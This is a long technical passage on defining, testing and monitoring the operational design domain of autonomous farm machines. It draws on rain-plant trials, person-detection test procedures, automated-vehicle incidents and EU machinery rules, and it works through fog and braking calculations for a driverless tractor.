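AWARD, an EU project on automated goods vehicles in harsh weather, ran tests in artificial rain at a proving ground in St. Valentin, Austria. Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report*. The site's outdoor rain plant is about 80 m long and 10 m high and produces either 20–30 mm or 100 mm of rain per hour. In the weather classes that the project adopted, an average above 7.6 mm over an hour counts as heavy rain. The project tested higher rates because natural rain can exceed 100 mm per hour for a few minutes, and such peaks affect the sensors most. The tests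 therefore leave out drizzle, although a yard truck would probably spend many more hours in drizzle than in such heavy rain.

To choose the tests, the project rated every condition in a vehicle's ODD at 0, 0.5 or 1 for how likely it was and how severe its effects would be. It combined the conditions into more than 1,000 situations for each use case, removed the impossible ones and picked the most critical. The scenarios included a pallet in the lane, a pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle, a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, and a pedestrian approaching while the vehicle reversed.

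The team set the pass criteria before testing. For example, a vehicle approaching a stationary object at 30 km/h had to detect it from at least 19.5 m away, with no gap in detection longer than 0.2 seconds, and stop about 2 m short of it. A vehicle at that speed needs 18.5 m to stop if it reacts in 0.8 seconds and brakes gently. The team ran each scenario about 20 times. That is enough to check consistency, but even if every run succeeds, it can rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

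| Vehicle and test speed | Rain of 20–30 mm/h | Rain of 100 mm/h | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamag container transporter, 20 km/h | Repeated emergency stops when driving forward | Immediate emergency stops, no scenario possible | Missed a pallet 14.4 cm high |
| EZTug port tractor, 20 km/h | Slowed to about 10 km/h, passed the scenarios tested | Immediate emergency stops, no scenario possible | Suspected blind spots |
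| EZTow baggage tractor, 15 km/h | Good performance | Not yet able to operate | Small blind spots at the sides |
| Forklift, 10 km/h | Few unnecessary stops | Few unnecessary stops, but drops on the camera lens | Missed objects 29 and 39 cm high; some hits or near misses with pedestrians from the side |

The stops had different causes. The Kamag's software lacked a rain filter, which the other vehicles had. On the EZTow, water collected near the laser scanners faster than it drained away, so the problem was mainly the housing. The Kamag still managed to park in reverse in the rain because its rear sensors were better protected.

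An emergency stop is a safe response to heavy rain, and it shows that the vehicle can enforce that limit of its ODD by itself. But stopping also ended the test, so the crew did not learn whether these vehicles would detect a pedestrian in 100 mm of rain per hour. A rain filter allows the vehicle to continue by discarding some of what the sensor picks up, which could include weak signals from a person. To find out, a team would have to repeat the pedestrian runs in the same rain with the filter on and off, which is much easier at a rain plant than on a farm.

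The objects that the forklift missed are also worrying because they were about as low as a person lying on the ground, who is often less than 30 cm high. A crew that tests only with upright pedestrians would not notice if the forklift missed people lying down.

The vehicle must also stop in time after it detects a pedestrian. When somebody entered the EZTow's safety zone from behind a parked car, the vehicle began to slow after about 0.3 seconds but took two seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s crosses the 1.35 m wide zone at the vehicle's side in 0.84 seconds. Kivikangas and colleagues recommend braking harder or widening the zone by about 10 cm. Widening the zone would add only 0.06 seconds, so harder braking seems the better choice.

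The project used simulation for tests that were too dangerous or that needed snow, which the site could not produce. In one set, a pedestrian ran out at 10 km/h from behind a parked car. The simulated EZTow could not avoid a collision if it was at most 7.5 m away, or at most 10 m with a fully loaded trailer.

In another set of tests, the loaded vehicle turned right while a pedestrian crossed diagonally from 2.5 m away. It hit the pedestrian in dry weather and in rain of 20 mm per hour, but not in rain of 100 mm per hour or in snow, because the weather had disturbed its sensors and it had already slowed down. The worst weather is therefore not always the most dangerous, and a team that tests only in extreme weather may miss collisions that happen in milder conditions.

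The simulation did not include the sensor housing, so it could not reproduce the water that collected there on the real vehicle. A tractor maker simulating thousands of combinations would face the same problem with mud and dust on the lens unless someone measured them first. Kivikangas and colleagues judged all four vehicles fit to continue with tests at the operational sites, but only under human supervision.

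### A British field test with pass marks

The Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet) has written a test simple enough to run on an ordinary farm. The University of Lincoln's *Participant Information Sheet* (2025) lists ARRNet's members as the university's agri-food institute, the UK Agri-Tech Centre, Harper Adams University and the Manufacturing Technology Centre. The procedures date from September 2025 and are part of a demonstration of a testing framework, so they are not a standard.

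A robot must pass two preliminary tests. The first is offline, and ARRNet's *HRI* (2025) describes the second, which covers only detection. The robot may stand still while adults, dummies and objects appear at different distances and angles. The adults wear light, dark or high-visibility clothing, may carry a tray or box, and may be partly hidden. An observer records whether the robot signals each one, and the detection rate is the number of successful detections divided by the number of trials. The procedure requires the robot to pass before moving on but sets no minimum detection rate.

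ARRNet's *Safety* (2025) describes the main test, in which the robot drives towards an obstacle. It applies to robots that take up less than 2 m² of ground and work in places such as polytunnels, greenhouses and drilled fields. The conditions are:

- a straight path 10–20 m long and 2–4 m wide, on firm, dry paving, gravel or grass
- light of 100–1,000 lux for robots that use cameras, a temperature of 10–30 °C and humidity of up to 80%
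- a robot speed of about 0.5–1.0 m/s, in fully autonomous mode
- one obstacle per trial: a dummy 1.6–1.8 m tall, a trolley about 1 m high, or a cardboard box with sides of 0.4–0.8 m

The obstacle stands in the path or moves into it sideways at up to 1 m/s, five seconds before the robot arrives. In one part of the test, the robot has to stop. In the other, a robot that can steer around obstacles may do so while the crew tracks its path. The crew repeats each trial at least five times. To pass, the robot has to

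- detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials
- react within 0.5 seconds of detecting it
- keep at least 300 mm away from it
- stop within 50 mm of the calculated point
- avoid every collision.

To meet the 95% rule in five trials, a robot must detect the dummy every time, since four out of five is only 80%. But a robot that misses the dummy 45% of the time would still pass five trials in a row about once in 20 attempts. If the laboratory runs 20 trials and counts them together, the rule allows one miss.

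The five-second rule makes the moving obstacle fairly easy to handle. At its top speed, the robot is still 5 m away when the dummy enters its path, so the test does not cover a person stepping out from behind a row of plants 1 m ahead. The dummy also moves fairly slowly, at 1 m/s. ARRNet cites ISO 13855, a standard on safe distances from machines, for this speed, while AWARD took a walking speed of 1.6 m/s from the same standard.

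### How much of the ODD a pass covers

A useful comparison is the newer *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) from DGUV Test, which belongs to the German statutory accident insurers. The procedure has applied since 1 February 2026 to camera-based systems for construction and farm machines. It is meant for systems that warn an operator, and the machine stands still throughout the test.

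A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions, once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without. The person then stands in at least 10 more positions with about a third of the body hidden, again in both outfits. That makes at least 60 tests, and the system has to detect the person in every one. It must also not mistake a cylinder about 1 m high for a person, even when the cylinder has the colours of a high-visibility vest. The cylinder test discourages manufacturers from trying to pass with a system that warns about everything.

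The table compares both procedures with the tractor cultivating a stubble field, after the narrowing of its ODD.

| Condition | ARRNet stopping test | DGUV Test | Cultivating tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.8–3.6 km/h | Stationary | 4–12 km/h |
| Ground | Firm and dry | Flat | Stubble and loosened soil, slopes up to 10% |
| Light | 100–1,000 lux | 50–80,000 lux | Day and night, including low sun |
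| Air | Humidity up to 80% | No heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke | Visibility down to 50 m, including the tractor's own dust |
| Person's height | 1.6–1.8 m | 1.5–1.9 m | Any, including children |
| Posture | Upright | Standing or kneeling | Standing, crouching, sitting or lying |

Strictly speaking, a pass in the ARRNet test covers none of the tractor's ODD, because the fastest test speed is below the tractor's slowest working speed. The procedure's makers had much smaller robots in mind. Even if a crew ran it on stubble at the tractor's speeds, on every soil and slope and in every kind of light, it would test only upright adults in dust-free air. Those conditions account for 576 of the 24,576 possible combinations in the earlier example, or about 2%.

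The light limits would be a problem even for a small robot. Outdoor daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux, so passing a test at 1,000 lux does not show that a robot's cameras will work in a sunny field. The German procedure's upper limit of 80,000 lux is much closer to the light in which farm machines operate.

Neither procedure requires a child-sized target. KAN (2025), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, holds that person detection on driverless farm machines must cover third parties, especially children, as well as workers. The dark child dummy in Osnabrück comes closest to meeting that demand. However, it stands upright on a machine that moves smoothly over concrete, whereas a tractor shakes its sensors and straw may hide part of the child.

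A manufacturer can therefore use the Osnabrück method to learn how weather affects a sensor, and a field procedure to check that the complete machine stops. It still has to test weather, rough ground and work in combination. The AI-TEST-FIELD project, also from the Osnabrück area, is working towards such tests. *Field Trials and Evaluation Methods for Sensors used in Perception Systems* (Krause, Röttgermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test track on a field that records sensor data automatically, in single trials and in continuous long-term ones. The researchers derive the test cases from an analysis of triggering conditions, then transfer the work to real machines that are mowing or tilling. The machinery makers Krone and Lemken are partners and want to use the results for their own autonomous machines.

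Unlike natural fog, real tillage dust can be produced on demand, so testers don't have to choose between natural and artificial weather. On dry soil, a second tractor with a cultivator can raise dust upwind of the test, and an almanac gives the time of low sun to the minute. On a clear, dry evening, the crew could test whether the tractor detects a child-sized dummy lying in dense dust against the sun. If the sun is low enough for an hour and each run takes five minutes, the crew can complete 12 runs in an evening. To rule out a miss rate of 1% in this one situation, the crew would need 299 runs without a miss, or about 25 such evenings, but the cultivation season lasts only a few weeks.

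## Keeping the machine inside the tested conditions, and widening them

A test result applies only to the conditions tested, so the manufacturer can rely on it after the sale only if the tractor stays inside its operational design domain (ODD).

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the current conditions measured by the vehicle's sensors satisfy the ODD specification. A monitor can therefore check only what the machine measures, and measurement methods remain largely unstandardised. A map boundary can enforce limits on fixed features of a site, such as slope. Fog and dust change while the tractor works, so monitoring them requires sensors.

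### Boundaries on a map

A geofence is a boundary stored as coordinates, which the machine compares with its satellite position. The farm machinery industry calls the area where a machine may work by itself an autonomous operating zone. According to the scope published by BSI, the industry's standard on these zones covers designing machines to prevent "unintended excursions beyond the boundary", but not the zone itself. Someone other than the manufacturer therefore has to make sure the boundary is in the right place.

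The tractor has to start braking before it reaches the geofence. If it reacts in one second and brakes at 2 m/s², it needs about 6 m to stop from 12 km/h, plus an allowance for position error. The whole outline of the machine also has to stay inside the geofence. A sprayer 48 m wide whose centre stays 20 m inside the field can still reach 4 m over the footpath beside the field.

A geofence can exclude areas inside its outer boundary. The old well in one of Felske and colleagues' scenarios, for example, would need a circle around it that the tractor may not enter. Geofences can also be temporary. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials in California can request one, and the company must then direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. A farmer could similarly close a corner of the field while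 somebody repairs a drain there.

However, a geofence controls only where a machine works. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes from early 2024 in which the geofence worked correctly. Both involved Ford cars with BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. Ford lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on certain mapped highways, and both cars were on such highways. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in its lane, without braking, and killed the other driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford, also without braking, hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit and killed their drivers.

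The NTSB attributed the crashes mainly to the Ford drivers, who were distracted, and one of whom had also been drinking. But it found that the combination of a stationary car, highway speed and darkness was likely beyond the capabilities of the Fords' collision avoidance systems. To avoid false alarms, Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, yet the hands-free mode worked up to 80 mph. Ford also did not restrict the mode in work zones with reduced speed limits. After an earlier crash in Delray Beach, Florida, NTSB investigators had criticised Tesla for failing to limit its system to the conditions for which it was designed. Ford had limited its system by type of road, but not adequately for speed or roadworks.

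A tractor maker should therefore set each limit by the weakest function the machine needs under those conditions. If the tractor steers well at 12 km/h in the dark but detects people reliably only up to 8 km/h, the limit in the dark is 8 km/h. Unlike the Fords, the tractor has no driver who is supposed to brake.

### When a sensor or a brake gets worse

The limits in an ODD assume a machine in good condition. Colwell's 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed changing the ODD during operation to match what the vehicle can still do. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) summarises a paper by Colwell and others on how this works. Health monitors check the components, and a manager program uses their reports to work out which ODD restrictions now apply. A supervisor program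 then selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

For the cultivating tractor, the restrictions might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Monitor's report | Restricted ODD | What the tractor does |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the lens halves the detection range | Twice the visibility at any given speed | Slows down, or stops in fog and dust |
| The brakes are weaker than normal | Level ground only | Leaves the sloping part of the field |
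| The position error grows from 5 cm to 2 m | No work within 10 m of the boundary | Leaves the headland for later |
| The radar has failed but the camera works | Daylight without dust | Stops at dusk or when dust rises |

Colwell built the system on the university's research vehicle. This shows that the system is feasible, but not how much safer it makes a vehicle. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that after some faults the vehicle must still be able to continue with reduced abilities, while after others it only has to reach a safe stop.

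Restricting the ODD during operation adds testing work, because the team has to test every state in which the tractor may keep working. Four components that can each work or fail give 16 states. It is probably better to let the tractor keep working in two or three of these states and stop it in all the others.

### Fog closes in on the stubble field

Suppose the tractor is cultivating level ground at 10 km/h when fog begins to form. To avoid hitting a person who walks towards it, the tractor has to detect them from a distance of at least

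*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*) + *c*.

The first two terms give the distance the tractor covers while it reacts and brakes. The third gives the distance the person walks in that time, and *c* is the gap that should remain when the tractor stops. With a reaction time *t* of one second, a deceleration *a* of 2 m/s² on damp stubble, a walking speed *w* of 1.6 m/s and a gap *c* of 2 m, the tractor needs a detection range of 10.5 m at 10 km/h and 6.6 m at 5 km/h.

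Suppose also that the camera detects a crouching child in dark clothes at a quarter of the visibility distance, and that visibility falls by half a metre every second.

| Time | Visibility | Detection range | At 10 km/h | At 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 200 m | 50 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 3 min 20 s | 100 m | 25 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 5 min | 50 m | 12.5 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
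| 5 min 20 s | 40 m | 10 m | Too late | Stops in time |
| 5 min 50 s | 25 m | 6.3 m | Too late | Too late |

The narrowed ODD ends at a visibility of 50 m, so the tractor should stop after five minutes, while its detection range is still 2 m longer than necessary. Slowing to 5 km/h instead would let it work less than a minute longer in fog that thickens this fast, but all night if visibility stayed around 40 m. However, the tractor may work below 50 m only if the specification contains a conditional limit for the lower speed and the crew has tested detection at that visibility.

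Lag in the visibility sensor can use up the 2 m of spare range. If the sensor reports an average over the past minute, its reading lags by half a minute, during which visibility falls by 15 m. When the display shows 50 m, the true visibility is 35 m and the detection range is less than 9 m. By then the tractor has driven for 14 seconds, or 39 m, without being able to stop for the child in time. The lowest safe visibility at 10 km/h is 42 m. With 15 m added for the lag and 5 m for sensor error, the tractor would have to stop at a reading of 62 m. If the sensor averages over only ten seconds, the allowance for lag is 2.5 m and the existing limit of 50 m is just enough. However, a shorter average also reacts to every brief patch of fog, so the tractor will stop unnecessarily more often.

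When the tractor drives down the 10% slope that its ODD permits, gravity cancels about half of the assumed braking. The tractor then needs a detection range of 14.5 m at 10 km/h, which requires 58 m of visibility. On such a slope, it could meet every limit in its ODD and still be unable to stop in time.

*Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from Fraunhofer IKS, analyses the same kind of change for a car following another vehicle on a motorway. When it starts to rain, a distance that was safe becomes too short. The car can drop back, but this takes time, and meanwhile it must be able to brake hard enough if the vehicle in front does. The researchers derive thresholds for the braking capacity and for the time needed to become safe again, which determine whether the car may continue or has to stop. A tractor, by contrast, can anticipate slopes because they are on its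 map. It can slow to 8 km/h before it reaches one, which reduces the required detection range to just under 12 m.

### Stopping safely

A machine that reaches the edge of its ODD has to enter a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as a "stable, stopped condition". But stopping is not always safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) refers to simulations in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line. The car can cause a rear-end collision, depending on how hard it brakes and how quickly the driver behind reacts.

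A tractor that stops in the middle of a stubble field is much less likely to cause a collision. It could still cause one if someone is driving another tractor through the same fog, or if it stops on the headland with its implement across a farm track. The manufacturer should therefore make the tractor finish any turn before stopping, if the way is clear, and switch on its lights when it stops.

Handing the tractor over to a remote supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor sees the same grey pictures. Brettin and colleagues also warn that a remote operator who steers a vehicle outside its ODD may lose the connection, and then neither the operator nor the automated system can bring it to a suitable stop. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator.

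The specification also needs a rule for restarting. If the tractor stops when visibility falls to 50 m and starts again at 51 m, it may stop and start repeatedly. It could wait until visibility has stayed above 70 m for five minutes, though it would lose some working time.

### When the visibility sensor is impaired too

The fog calculation assumed that the tractor has an accurate measure of visibility. If the tractor estimates visibility with the same camera that it uses to detect people, a dirty lens or low sun can make both the estimate and the detection unreliable.

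This may have happened on American roads. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras. Tesla had added software meant to detect when the cameras' performance deteriorates and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne particles, or it warned the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved to a more detailed stage of the investigation in March 2026 and has not yet decided whether the cars have a defect.

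In July it sent Tesla a list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would also serve a tractor maker as a checklist, since it asks for:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the time between an obscurity first coming into view and the system recognising it
- the time from there to the first alert, and from the alert to disengagement
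- the conditions in which the system keeps working although it recognises them
- the conditions that it cannot recognise at all.

A driverless tractor has nobody to alert, so its maker should measure how long it takes to stop. Conditions that trigger no warning are the hardest to identify because they don't appear in the warning log. A crew can search for them by exposing the lens to dust, water and glare while a separate instrument measures visibility.

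The tractor can also carry a dedicated visibility sensor. Suppose this sensor and the camera each miss fog once in 100 cases. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. If one failure in ten has a common cause, such as dew on both lenses, both miss it about once in 900 cases. The second sensor should therefore use a different physical principle and sit in a different place. The team could also put reflective posts at known positions along the field edge. If the map shows a post 50 m ahead and the camera cannot detect it, that is a reason for the tractor to stop.

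*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses AI models that process images and text to recognise ODD conditions in camera pictures. These models could help with conditions that no instrument measures, such as a construction site at the field edge, but they also depend on the camera.

A working visibility sensor is not enough if the detection software also depends on a condition that the specification omits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, explains that the limits of an ODD do not always match those of the software's training data. The tractor in the earlier example would need another monitor that compares current pictures with the training data to notice the green shoots among the stubble.

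### Using outside weather data

Weather services can warn of fog before it reaches the tractor, and their instruments don't get dusty when the tractor cultivates. But a station several kilometres away may report clear air while fog fills a hollow in the field.

Such data can arrive late, as the robotaxi company Waymo found. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car without passengers came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo later recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it had already used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads.

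In May, a downpour flooded streets in Atlanta. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty Waymo got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued a flood warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. A passenger quoted by the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) said that her taxi got stuck in a flooded church car park when it tried to pull over for safety.

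Machine makers can learn more from the April incident, in which the car detected the water but did not stop. The test for each ODD limit therefore needs to cover the whole sequence, from measuring the condition to bringing the machine to a standstill. The car park case shows that the place where the machine stops must also be inside the ODD. A tractor that drives to a designated parking spot in heavy rain may have to cross the wettest part of the field.

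It seems sensible to use outside data only to restrict the machine. A fog warning can stop the tractor or raise its safety margin, but a forecast of clear air should never override a sensor that detects fog.

### Widening the conditions

Farmers will want the tractor to work in more conditions than the first version allows. Waymo's freeway service shows what can go wrong when a company widens its ODD. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* records six events in April 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo paused the service in May and gradually resumed it from the end of July.

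On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure near San Francisco, and that the department found that such incursions kept happening despite Waymo's corrective actions. Nobody was hurt near the construction site. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that after the ban, Waymo took its cars off freeways in all its markets. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports two more recalls later that month.

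Adding the single attribute "freeway" also brought closed ramps, night-time roadworks and police officers directing traffic into the ODD. A tractor maker who adds maize stubble also adds stiff stalks, a later harvest, lower sun and more fog. The team should write scenarios for the addition, as it did for the original ODD, before deciding what to test.

A company that adds an operating condition also needs a way to withdraw it. Waymo could restrict its whole fleet within a day because it owns the cars. A tractor maker would have to send a software update to machines that belong to farmers, possibly in the middle of the season, so it should get their permission beforehand.

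Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes a method for working out what a change in operating conditions affects. It distinguishes between starting small and expanding, moving to a new region, and moving to a different field of use, such as from a warehouse to public roads. In each case the manufacturer has already paid for an expensive safety analysis and wants to repeat as little of it as possible.

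Engineers first link each element of the ODD to the hazards, safety requirements and other results that depend on it. They also assign elements to broader concepts, such as "Humans at Risk", so they can compare warehouse workers with pedestrians. When an element changes, a program follows the links and lists everything that needs rechecking. The program can only follow links that engineers have recorded, so if nobody noted that soil type affects dust and dust affects detection, a new soil will not lead to new detection tests. Fraunhofer IESE reports that it refined the method in projects with industry, but gives no figures for the work saved.

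Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, write the widened ODD as a union:

ODD_new = ODD_old ∪ ODD_extension

If the machine itself stays the same, the team has to test only the extension. But if the team retrains the detection software to cope with maize stubble, the software may get worse on wheat stubble, and the old results no longer prove anything about it. The team can rerun a random sample of the old tests. If it reruns 59 and all give the same results as before, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the old results have changed. It should also rerun every test for the hazards with the highest ratings.

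Adding one range at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a new failure, but it does not reduce the number of combinations. The earlier example had 24,576 combinations for one implement and three soils. A second implement and a fourth soil add 40,960 more, whether the team introduces them together or one at a time. Of these, 8,192 combine the new implement with the new soil, and a team that tests each addition only against the original ODD will miss all of them.

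### Adding a second implement

Suppose the approved implement is a cultivator 5 m wide, and the manufacturer wants to add one that is 8 m wide and 3 tonnes heavier. The software, the sensors and all the other limits stay the same. Following the links from "implement" might produce this list:

| Hazard | What the new implement changes | Work to redo | Old results that still count |
|---|---|---|---|
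| Tractor does not detect a person ahead | More dust, perhaps more shaking | Detection tests in light and dense dust | Tests without dust, if measurements show no extra shaking |
| Tractor stops too late | More weight | All 48 braking combinations | None |
| Implement hits a person at the side | Reaches 4 m to each side instead of 2.5 m, and swings out further in turns | Detection at the sides, turning tests | None for the wider zone |
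| Tractor restarts with a person behind it | Hides more of the ground | Detection behind the machine | None |
| Machine crosses the field boundary | Greater width and swing | Geofence margins, turns at the edge | Accuracy of the satellite position |
| Implement does not lift on command | New valves and electronics | This part of the hazard analysis, fault tests | Fault tests of the tractor's own steering |

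In a three-wise test suite, the new implement must appear with every pair of values of the other attributes. The two longest lists have four values each, so the team needs at least 16 further tests, far fewer than the minimum of 64 for a complete suite. Braking and side detection also need their own tests.

The extra weight also raises the minimum visibility the tractor needs, a limit that seems unrelated to the implement. If the tractor and the first cultivator weigh 10 tonnes together, the new combination weighs 13 tonnes. With the same braking force and the implement lifted out of the soil, the deceleration falls from 2 m/s² to about 1.5 m/s². At 10 km/h on level ground, the tractor then needs a detection range of 11.8 m, and therefore a visibility of 47 m. With the allowances for sensor error and a ten-second average, it has to stop when the visibility reading falls to 55 m instead of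 50 m.

The team can write this as a conditional limit, so that farmers with the lighter cultivator don't lose any hours. The tractor's software then has to be set for the implement attached. If a farmer attaches the heavy one while the software is still set for the light one, the tractor will keep working in fog too thick for it to stop in time. The implement should identify itself electronically, and the tractor should not start without that signal.

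## What standards and regulators ask to see

Once a team has set limits on its machine's operating conditions and tested the machine, it has to convince a public authority, an independent test body or the manufacturer's own safety department that the work is good enough. The approval rules for road vehicles explicitly require an operational design domain (ODD). The European law on machines does not use the term, but it requires much of the same information.

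### The European rules for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some publications still give the original date of 14 January, which the EU later corrected. In January 2026, CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) sought more time for those provisions. An amendment in July changed the rules on AI but did not change the general date, as the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy confirms.

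The Regulation is the first European law to define autonomous mobile machinery. Under its definition, such a machine has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions throughout its travel and working area without "permanent interaction of an operator".

The Machinery Regulation covers a driverless combine harvester but probably not the cultivating tractor. It excludes farm tractors that come under the EU's separate tractor law, although it covers the machinery mounted on them and treats the cultivator as "interchangeable equipment". Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025), in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture*, point out that the tractor law does not address autonomous vehicles. Hipp and Hummel (2024), in *Rechtliche Grundlagen*, a presentation for the machinery association VDMA, still listed legal questions among the industry's open tasks. A tractor maker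 would be sensible to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements anyway, since a walker faces much the same danger from the tractor as from the combine.

The manufacturer starts with a risk assessment that determines the machine's limits. These include its intended use, which an ODD can describe, and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse" that follows from predictable human behaviour. A manufacturer therefore cannot remove a danger by leaving it out of the specification. If farmers are likely to forget the frost check, the assessment has to include a machine on frozen ground, even though the ODD excludes it. The European Union also sets the order in which manufacturers must reduce risks: first remove the hazard through design, then add protective devices, and only then warn the user about what remains, for example by stating an exclusion in the manual.

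Under the Regulation, an autonomous machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. It must do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. The Regulation therefore requires at least one of the two measures described earlier for the cow, a fence or detection.

The brakes must keep the machine safe under all the load, speed, ground and slope conditions that the manufacturer allows. A harvester that could not stop in time on a permitted slope would not meet this requirement. The instructions must also describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones, but the European Union does not prescribe a format.

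Where relevant, the machine needs a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or through a device. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

This is a problem in fog, when the supervisor can see little of the working area. Read literally, the rule would even block a remote stop command then, which is almost certainly not its purpose. The control system has to perform the safety functions by itself in any case.

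### What goes into the file

The manufacturer compiles a technical file and keeps it available to the authorities for at least ten years. It describes the machine and its intended use, and includes the risk assessment and test results. If safety depends on sensor data, the European Union also asks for a description, "where appropriate", of the system's capabilities and limitations, and of how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it.

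These requirements give an assessor good grounds to ask for an ODD, but no way to judge whether the tests are sufficient. The Regulation doesn't set a required number of tests, a required level of coverage, or a maximum failure rate for detecting people. A manufacturer could submit 64 tests or 27,648 and, in either case, say that it had described its testing.

In the European Union, autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. Data from one cultivation season could therefore expire just as the next begins. The record's only permitted purpose is to show an authority that the machine conforms. A team that wants to compare seasons or widen its ODD should plan a separate log.

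### Which machines need an outside assessment

Under the Regulation, a manufacturer may need an outside assessor if its product is listed in a two-part annex, but not just because the product is autonomous. Part A includes safety components whose behaviour evolves, fully or partially, through machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. An independent body must always assess these systems. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these devices themselves if they follow a harmonised standard (one that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law) that covers the relevant requirements.

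In one common procedure, the independent body examines the technical file and a specimen of the machine, and can request more specimens for its own tests. It depends heavily on how clearly the manufacturer has described the operating conditions, because testing a machine at one site in May shows little about how it will perform in dust in September.

It is unclear how far Part A reaches, for example whether it covers a person detection network that uses machine learning but is frozen before sale, so that its behaviour no longer evolves. Piovaccari and colleagues read the category broadly and include autonomous farm machines with machine learning. The British government, whose memorandum the Department for the Economy reproduces, expects relatively few machines currently meet the related threshold for high-risk AI. A manufacturer should raise the question with an independent body before testing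 begins, because the answer may determine whether an outsider will examine the test suite.

The amendment of July 2026 addresses an overlap between the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act, both of which could have applied to a camera system that detects people. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission must write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These requirements cover matters such as risk management, data quality and the reporting of serious incidents. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. In August 2026, no harmonised standard on AI existed under the Machinery Regulation.

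### ISO 18497 and its gaps

For farm machines, the main standard is ISO 18497. The 2024 edition has four parts:

- Part 1 contains design principles and vocabulary, including the categories from partially automated to autonomous.
- Part 2 covers obstacle protective systems, which keep the machine from hitting people and objects.
- Part 3 covers autonomous operating zones.
- Part 4 covers verification methods and validation principles.

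Part 4 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) excludes forestry and work on public roads, including the braking and steering requirements that apply there. A tractor is therefore outside its scope while crossing a village street between two fields. Mines have a separate standard, ISO 17757, which Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues used to extend their list of attributes.

The participants in the 2024 VDMA workshop judged the standard's test cases insufficient, but no detailed reasons have been published. One likely reason is that Part 4 only offers principles to help others write more specific requirements. Another is that the test obstacle represents a seated human body, so testing with it cannot show whether a machine detects a child lying in the stubble.

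Hipp and Hummel write that the manufacturers want a test to show the probability that a given sensor, with given software and in a given situation, detects a given object at a given distance. Such a result would fit an ODD well, because the "situation" could be one combination of the ODD's attributes. They also report that CEMA was drafting a standard for autonomous soil work, which is what the cultivating tractor does, and planned to deliver it to ISO in 2025.

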